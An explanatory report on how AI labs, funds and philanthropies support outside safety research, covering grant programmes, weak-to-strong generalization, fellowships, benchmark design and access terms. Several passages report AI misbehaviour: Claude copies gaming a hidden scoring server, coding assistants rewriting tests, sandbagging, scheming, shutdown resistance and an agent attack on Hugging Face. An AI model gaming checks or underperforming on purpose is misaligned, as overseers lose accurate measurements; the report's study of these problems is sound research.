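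At first, an independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, managed the grants for the labs. For the first round, in April 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited researchers rather than holding an open competition. They were to develop new ways of evaluating frontier models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, meaning those already in use.

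Under this rule, researchers usually didn't need a lab's permission to study a model, because they could buy access to it like any other customer. The labs also avoided arguments about which outsiders could see their unreleased work. But grantees couldn't use the money to look for failures that arise before a model's release, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

In late 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited proposals for its second round on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and chose 11, which share over $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum named the recipients in December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming without access to a model's internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform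 in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying the role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents.

The Meridian Institute, the fund's independent administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, so the labs' own industry body now manages a fund that pays people to study the labs' models. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at what it considers urgent bottlenecks.

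There is no sign that the forum has turned down a project because it might embarrass a member, and the second-round calls went out before the handover. The forum describes the review of proposals as rigorous. Still, a researcher whose proposal might produce bad news for a large lab now has more reason to hesitate. The forum could remove much of this worry by giving the remaining money to another independent administrator.

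The fund has supported at least one tool that other researchers can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, used its support to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help someone fix practical problems in experiments with viruses. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would need this practical knowledge, which published protocols often leave out. The test contains 322 expert-validated questions and includes original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to interpret images as well as recall facts. The Frontier Model Forum says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological risks.

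A high score on this test would show that a model can give good advice, but not that a beginner could carry it out. To find out whether beginners could, the forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded a separate laboratory study. The plan was for novices to attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with help from a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The funders let an independent board of biosafety and national security experts decide whether and when to release the results.

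### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project channels lab funding to researchers through a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI opened the project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Another £12 million followed in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It assessed each one's relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted.

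The 60 grants average about £450,000 and range from £50,000 to £1 million. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how people might control AI systems. They are asking, for example, what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

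By late 2026 these grants were only about nine months old, so it is too early to judge the project by its findings.

OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 average-sized projects. OpenAI joined after reviewers had vetted the proposals, so it could not rewrite the questions. A lab that joins before a call for proposals has more opportunity to influence the topics, though there's no evidence that Anthropic influenced them here.

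The Alignment Project is one of the larger funds of its kind, and it is still small by the standards of one lab's revenue. The Tech Portal's figures allow an estimate for January to March 2026, the quarter in which the institute announced the awards. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue, and its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion:

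Second quarter: $16.96 billion / 1.47 ≈ $11.54 billion

First quarter: $33.24 billion − $16.96 billion − $11.54 billion ≈ $4.74 billion

The whole fund, with contributions from governments, companies and philanthropies, was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution ($7.5 million for £5.6 million). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $53 million a day, so the fund was equal to roughly 16 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

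When UK AISI announced the first Alignment Project awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. In a later notice in *The Alignment Project*, the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice doesn't explain the change. The institute deliberately recruited economists, mathematicians and others from outside the field, and some of them may return to their old subjects if they can't see where their next grant will come from.

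### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit was a small donor until recently. It received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, paid its grants mainly from savings and ended the year with $14.7 million in assets. It also controlled the OpenAI companies. In 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, which Observer valued at around $130 billion in March 2026.

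The Foundation and the company also share people. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Inside Philanthropy reports that two of the Foundation's directors, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models and can delay their release. Zaremba, who runs the Foundation's AI Resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI.

This arrangement gives the Foundation a large financial interest in what its grantees find. If a study of an OpenAI model reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation's stake would lose $1.3 billion, ten times the $130 million it was preparing to give through the resilience programme. But the Foundation exists to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, and its directors could reasonably decide that an early warning was worth the loss. Their familiarity with OpenAI's problems might also help them choose useful projects. A grantee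 would still be wise to get a guarantee of its freedom to publish before starting work.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without a firm end date. Taylor (2026) said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs, resilience and community programmes, about 130 times what the nonprofit gave in 2024. According to Zaremba, it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants by mid-2026. The two smaller sums are steps towards larger commitments, so adding all three figures would count some of the money more than once.

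The Foundation has not published how much of the $130 million will go to model safety. Zaremba lists model safety as one of four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Taylor says the Foundation's work on it includes independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's total funding, but the real share could be very different.

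The OpenAI Foundation had also been slow to name the recipients. On 1 October 2026, its home page still presented Zaremba's essay as the latest news from the resilience programme. The Foundation gave more detail about some of its other grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 community organisations that would share $50 million.

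The delay may be justified, since contracts for safety testing could take longer to negotiate than grants to arts organisations, and some biosecurity groups may not want publicity. But until the Foundation names the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether it is paying people to examine OpenAI's own models or mostly funding work on other risks.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Philanthropy can give researchers an income that no lab controls. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, awarded $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes Redwood as running on this grant. Redwood could therefore investigate the behaviour of OpenAI's agents without needing OpenAI's money to keep operating.

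Much more money may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan points out that the figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The figure also covers giving to all causes, and nobody has said how much would go to AI safety.

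Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, the most in any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company matches employees' donations of shares, and about half of its staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit'*.

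In October Anthropic added a plan for a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund and the other pledges would together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. The offer price of $83 a share valued the shares then outstanding at about $1.1 trillion, so 20% would be worth about $220 billion.

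Anthropic would own the new fund outright, so it would be more like the company's direct grants than an independent foundation. Stockholders must approve the first 5% of shares. The board could then add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, but wouldn't have to. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it will govern the fund or when it will start giving money away. Anthropic has suggested uses that include donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Alignment research might qualify, but Anthropic hasn't promised to fund it.

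Some critics object to this kind of company philanthropy even when it is generous. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, doubts that any AI company will voluntarily set aside enough for everyone its products affect. She told the Associated Press that the public, not the companies, should decide what the companies owe (*Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, 2026). In safety research, her objection applies most strongly to direct grants and company-owned funds, and less to programmes like the Alignment Project, where a public body chooses the recipients.

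The value of wealth held in shares can also change quickly. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $55 billion. The first trade was at $111.50, about 34% higher, at which the same stake would have been worth about $74 billion. That one-morning gain of $19 billion is more than 500 times the size of the Alignment Project. A drop in the share price could remove as much from charitable budgets just as quickly.

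If such a fall came because investors had lost confidence in AI, the labs might cut their own safety teams while donors were reducing their grants to outside researchers. The donors would also have a conflict of interest, since their own wealth could shrink if the research they fund found a serious problem with a lab's models.

This link is weaker when a donor's wealth comes from another source, as with Coefficient's existing grants. Donors can also weaken it by selling their shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. But Anthropic's co-founders have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, and most other existing holders face restrictions of up to 180 days. Employees who aren't founders can sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately, so some donations could arrive sooner. A nonprofit that hires now in expectation of the founders' money may have to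 wait until late 2027 for it, and can't know what the shares will be worth by then.

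## How a lab turns an internal problem into one outsiders can work on

Researchers who win a grant still need a problem they can study without a lab's private models and records. Labs often start with a much vaguer concern, such as "future models might deceive us." That concern is reasonable, but a graduate student can't test it until someone decides what would count as deception and where to look for it.

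### What a usable problem contains

Outsiders can start work quickly if a lab gives them:

- a precise question
- a model or dataset that shows the failure
- a measure of success
- tools they can run themselves

A coding assistant that can't find a bug may rewrite the program's tests instead. A lab could ask outsiders which kinds of training make this rarer, name a public model that does it, and supply a few hundred programming tasks with the software to run them. The lab could measure the share of tasks on which the model alters the tests. A model that refused every task would score perfectly on that measure, so the lab would also have to count how many bugs the model fixes.

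If the lab won't release its own model, the model is often the hardest part to supply. Sometimes a smaller public model has the same fault. Researchers can also train a fault into a model on purpose, creating what they call a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. If they are worried about systems nobody has built yet, they need a stand-in.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could supervise a model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for them to check. The OpenAI researchers had no such model, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place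 of the superhuman model.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

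PGR = (strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the large model it trained scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached its ceiling. The PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, a one-point change in the large model's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

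The outcome wasn't obvious beforehand. The large model had already learned a lot from reading text, so the labels might only need to show it which task to do. But training also rewarded it for matching the labels, so it might learn to copy their mistakes.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The large models almost always beat their supervisors, though by very different amounts:

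| Task | PGR from ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of the best simple change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 for some small gaps | Clear gains, mainly for larger students |
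| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | A gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

For the language questions, the researchers rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with its supervisor. For chess, they had the small model train a slightly larger one, which then trained an even larger one. For the preference task, they first trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

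None of these changes worked on all three tasks. Training through a chain of models, for example, helped little on the language questions and not at all on the preference task. The preference task had the worst results, and it is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

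Even the good results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be excellent at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas the large models in this experiment had difficulty copying a small model's errors. Larger students repeated those errors less often. The models' initial training text also included many human-level answers to similar questions. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear anywhere in its training text, which could make that knowledge harder to draw out.

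Another difficulty with PGR is that calculating it requires the correct answers, which people won't have for the tasks at issue. When Burns previewed the work in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, someone in the audience asked how anyone would know that a model had understood its supervisors' intentions. Burns said answering that would need a lot more science. He suggested checking whether the training labels fit only one way of doing the task or several that lead to very different answers. If several fit, people probably shouldn't trust the result.

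### What OpenAI released, and what others did with it

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) invited other researchers to fix the weaknesses in its analogy, find better methods and explain when they work. OpenAI published code with the paper under a permissive licence. The code runs on public models such as GPT-2 and Qwen, so a student with a rented GPU could try the experiment. OpenAI also released a separate version for image recognition. It warned that the code was "not well tested" and used somewhat different settings from the paper's, though the code gave similar results when the gap between models was large.

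OpenAI kept the GPT-4 base models and the ChatGPT preference data private, so outsiders could reproduce the general effect but couldn't check the preference result, arguably the most important one. They could try public preference data instead, and the repository includes an example plot for a dataset from Anthropic.

Burns had also promised over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, but OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into its Superalignment Fast Grants.

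In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the problem mathematically, using a simplified kind of classification. Benign overfitting is when a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still makes good predictions on new examples. Researchers still have to find out whether real language models behave like the simplified ones.

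*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the error of the strong model, or student. The main limits come from the quality of the weak supervisor and from training the student too hard on the supervisor's labels. The second limit fits OpenAI's earlier results on the preference task, where a student much larger than its supervisor often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions matter because the student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong.

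By 2026 weak-to-strong generalization had a large literature. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work on image models, debate between AI systems, and test examples that differ from the training examples. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses the idea to train models that check reasoning in biology, a use that has little to do with supervising superhuman AI. In November 2026, *Accuracy Is Not Value* was still addressing the basic question of how to choose a weak supervisor.

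OpenAI's problem attracted a lot of outside work, but this is only modest evidence that it was the right problem. Researchers like questions they can answer with cheap experiments or clean proofs, and neither may be able to answer the question of how to supervise a superhuman model.

The April 2026 study in which copies of Claude raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 also followed up OpenAI's paper. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat it. The researchers used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion, and each training run took less than two hours. They released the code, the datasets and the older methods they used for comparison. Their main task was predicting which chat answers people prefer. OpenAI had been unable to share its version of this task fully, but the new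 version used public data, so outsiders could work on it. Two of the researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on the original paper at OpenAI.

The study also showed how hard it is to design a measure that nobody can cheat. Wen and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the data and hid the correct answers on a separate server that returned only a score. Some copies of Claude worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. On the mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor.

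None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. They recommend testing the winning methods on entirely new datasets.

A lab also has to decide how much to guide researchers' methods. The copies of Claude did best when each had a different but vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they had to run full experiments before trying a small test of the idea. Human researchers may respond differently, but it seems reasonable for a lab to define the question and the measure strictly while giving researchers considerable freedom in how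 they work.

### Lists, tools, open models and prizes

Few problems come as complete as weak-to-strong generalization. Labs more often hand over one or two of the parts.

The easiest thing for a lab to publish is a list of questions. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) covers subjects such as scalable oversight and AI control, which means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Anthropic also refers fellowship applicants to the list for example projects. Unlike a benchmark, a list can include problems that nobody knows how to measure yet. But readers have to find their own models and data, and two teams working on the same item may define it so differently that nobody can compare their results.

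Tools such as Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program, help researchers who already have a question. Petri tests a model in invented situations and has another AI model score the transcripts. A researcher can describe a new situation in ordinary language instead of building a test from scratch. The scores are only as reliable as the judging model, so researchers need to read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

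Circuit tracing is a tool that produces an attribution graph, which partly shows the steps inside a model that led to a particular output. Anthropic says researchers can use the public version to draw and annotate these graphs for supported models, then test an explanation by changing an internal feature and seeing whether the output changes. The test matters because an explanation based on a graph can be convincing but wrong.

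Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, first released in 2024, gives outsiders a similar head start. The company had already published the weights of its Gemma 2 models. With Gemma Scope it added hundreds of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training so many would be expensive for a university group. Users choose their own research questions, but they can't assume that what they find in Gemma is also true of the company's larger, private Gemini models.

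A prize contest suits a lab that wants outsiders to find failures it hasn't noticed. In August 2025, OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize fund for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it had just released. Entrants on the competition site Kaggle could each submit up to five findings, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. OpenAI planned to have experts from its own staff and other labs judge the entries, and to publish the confirmed findings as a dataset for testing models.

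| Form | What the lab supplies | What outsiders have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Worked problem with code | Question, method, measure and software | Better methods, and whether they hold for frontier models |
| List of research directions | Questions | Models, data, measure and software |
| Open tool | A way to run or inspect tests | What to ask, and how far to trust the scores |
| Open weights with interpretability files | A model and a view of its internals | The question and the measure |
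| Prize contest | A model, rules and judges | The failures themselves |

Contests can bring in people who would never apply for a grant, and the sponsor pays only for results. But most entrants earn nothing, so contests are a poor way to support someone who needs a salary for two years. Competitors also have a reason to keep their findings secret until the deadline, and several may spend weeks on the same flaw. A contest is therefore better for finding flaws than for explaining or fixing them, which usually takes longer and may not succeed.

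### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Labs can also explain a problem to outsiders in person. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to spend four months on a safety project with guidance from the company's researchers. The researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one to develop with them. Fellows mostly use public models and APIs. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, but the notice for the 2026 cohorts required fluency in Python and permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

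More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. The figures in the notice for the 2026 cohorts were higher, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since some papers are never published and some people turn down offers. The newest fellows may also be writing up their results.

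That notice offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, which comes to roughly $125,000 over four months if each fellow gets the full computing budget:

17 weeks × $3,850 + 4 months × $15,000 ≈ $125,000

At that rate, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, or around two-thirds of the Alignment Project's total funding. This estimate leaves out the mentors' time, and the real figure could be quite different because earlier cohorts may have had other terms.

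Some of the projects are good examples of questions that outsiders can pick up. In one, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, even though the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, and filtering the data didn't stop it. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, which gives other researchers a specific condition to test and try to explain.

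Anthropic has also used some of the work directly. One fellow developed a method to block whole families of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and the company says the method became a key part of its safeguards for more dangerous models.

Anthropic is open about wanting the programme both to train outside researchers and to recruit employees, and it is hard to say which is the main purpose. In its 2026 notice, Anthropic asked for people who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, but it did not promise anyone an offer. A four-month project is a much better test of a researcher than an interview, because Anthropic can see their work before deciding whether to hire them.

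A fellow who joins Anthropic is still a safety researcher, probably with better models and more computing power, but can no longer study the company as an independent outsider. If the 35% figure applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined. Anthropic says it has helped many of the others into safety jobs at other organisations, but it gives no number.

The programme's effect on the field depends mostly on what the fellows would have done otherwise. If they would have stayed in physics or ordinary software engineering, the programme has enlarged the field, even after Anthropic hires some of them. But if they were already heading for university safety groups, it has taken some researchers away from those groups. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show which happened, and Anthropic is well placed to do this.

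The programme is also less likely than independent grants to produce ideas that differ from Anthropic's. Fellows choose among projects that the company's researchers already think are promising, so they are likely to share some of its blind spots. A university could reduce this problem by letting former fellows pursue their own question under a different supervisor.

### Measures that reward general capability

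A lab can do everything else well and still choose a safety measure that improves whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks how common this is. The title means presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including exam questions and school mathematics. After putting the test scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models:

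capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed.

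| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful help | −31.4% |
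| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table look very much like additional tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. GPQA is a particularly awkward case because its creators meant it for experiments on supervising models that know more than people.

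If a funder paid for higher TruthfulQA scores, a team could probably earn the money by switching to a bigger model. Ren and colleagues think the search for grants is one cause of safetywashing, since it gives researchers a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work. Companies have a similar reason when they want good publicity.

Sometimes a small change to the measure fixes the problem. Suppose one model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 80% right, while another is 95% confident and gets 95% right. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second (lower is better), because it also rewards accuracy. Across the language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1%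 correlation.

There are good reasons not to draw too much from these correlations. A property can be important even if it improves with capability, and people using today's models can't wait for better ones. The labs with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among models without chat training. The results are also from 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

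A stronger objection is that a correlation across different models is weak evidence about an experiment that compares two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to drop restrictions like using the same model once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder can enforce the restriction by specifying the model in its rules. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers did roughly this by comparing methods on the same small model.

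A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. It could be measuring something irrelevant, or mostly noise.

PGR partly avoids this problem because it compares the strong model with its own ceiling, and a better model usually raises the ceiling as well as the score. But PGR still varies with the model and the task. In OpenAI's experiments, larger student models had a higher PGR on the language questions and a lower one on chess. A team that could choose its own models and tasks could therefore make an ordinary method look impressive, so a lab using PGR to judge outside work would need to specify both in advance.

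## Access to models and internal records, and the conditions attached

Researchers can study weak-to-strong generalization with a public model and a rented GPU, but they need access to a lab's own systems to find out whether its monitoring would detect an agent hiding its actions. Labs grant this access in steps and usually attach more conditions to deeper access.

### Levels of access

The shallowest level of access is the public API. A researcher with an account can measure how often a released model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and anyone with an account can check the result. The lab risks little except embarrassment, since it already sells customers the same access. But the researcher is testing the model together with any filters the lab has added. If a question about a pathogen gets no answer, the model may have refused, or a separate program may have blocked the reply.

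Free credits buy more of the same access, which matters when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a model fails in about 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a researcher who runs 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and needs about 30,000 to reach 95%. At five cents each, 30,000 short conversations would cost $1,500, which many university groups could afford. If each test were a long agent task costing $5, 30,000 tests would cost $150,000. A lab that provides free access gives up some computing power and makes it more likely that someone will find a rare failure.

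The next level is an exemption from the usage rules, since testing whether a model would help build a weapon requires asking it to. The lab may also switch off its filters, or supply a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside cybersecurity and biology testers using models both with and without safeguards. Comparing the results shows whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or just declines to use it. Labs have made similar exceptions for each other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models with some of the external safeguards disabled. Granting this access is a serious risk for the lab, because a helpful-only model would be very useful to a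 criminal.

Outsiders with access to unreleased models can find a problem while the lab still has time to fix it. They can also study models that the lab uses internally and may never sell. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that interferes with the training of its successor. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches. A lab that gives outsiders access to unreleased models risks a leak about what its next product can do.

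Some safety questions require access to the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. For example, a model's answers alone may not show whether it behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Raw reasoning, which labs often hide from customers, can also help. OpenAI says it let some testers look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could. For the lab, the worst outcome of giving outsiders access would be theft of the model's weights.

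Training data and logs show how a model came to behave as it does. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, outsiders need these records to tell whether the lab trained it for that test. Logs can also show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. They are some of a lab's most valuable secrets, and they may contain customers' private conversations.

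The deepest level of access lets outsiders talk to staff. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. An engineer may know that people skip the documented procedure when they are busy. But the lab can't check in advance what the engineer will say, and a careless answer could reveal a secret unrelated to safety.

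Outsiders can sometimes contribute without running experiments. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups could repeat that, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the suggestions. The assessors could criticise the experiment but had to trust OpenAI to run it properly.

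### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Researchers with ordinary accounts usually lack the permission that labs give invited testers, and a test of whether a model will help with a crime looks a lot like an attempt to commit one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that labs make a legal and a technical promise to people who do such research in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue them if they follow rules such as reporting flaws responsibly, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the research.

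Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions. A promise not to sue does little to help a doctoral student whose account is suspended halfway through an experiment. But labs reasonably worry that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers beforehand, or that labs could offer a fair appeal to those they suspend.

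No major lab offered both protections when the proposal came out. Labs' existing legal promises mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding a way into a company's servers. OpenAI had extended its promise to academic research on model safety, though the scope was unclear. The embedded assessments of 2026 don't fill this gap, because their terms apply only to people a lab has invited in.

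### What OpenAI's testers agreed to in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. They allowed a tester to use the results for research or academic publication if:

- the use was not commercial
- it disclosed no confidential information without permission
- OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing

OpenAI defined confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, everything those models produced and the tester's own work with them. The definition covered individual versions, so if a tester examined an early version of a model in March and OpenAI launched a later version in June, the March results would stay confidential. The tester would have to get OpenAI's approval or repeat the work on the public model. Under the terms in one excerpt, most confidentiality lapsed after two years, by which time the results would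 be mostly out of date.

Even the terms of the contract were confidential, which made it hard for testers to tell readers what limits they had worked under.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR and Apollo Research that had come out after review. Those reports show that OpenAI let outsiders publish, but nobody outside the company can tell how many other reports, if any, it stopped. OpenAI also said that it offered every assessor payment or help with the cost of using its models, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

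### Two visits in the summer of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones, they first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers had spent eight hours a day on site doing nothing but reading them, each item would have had about seven seconds:

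3 people × 6 days × 8 hours = 144 hours

144 hours / 70,000 items ≈ 7.4 seconds per item

This helps explain why they relied on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' analysis often left out key details. He also said researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, so more days on site would have solved only part of the problem.

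The public still learned a great deal from the investigation, including how many agents had joined the attack, and six days of access to the right records proved more useful than months of access to a public API would have been.

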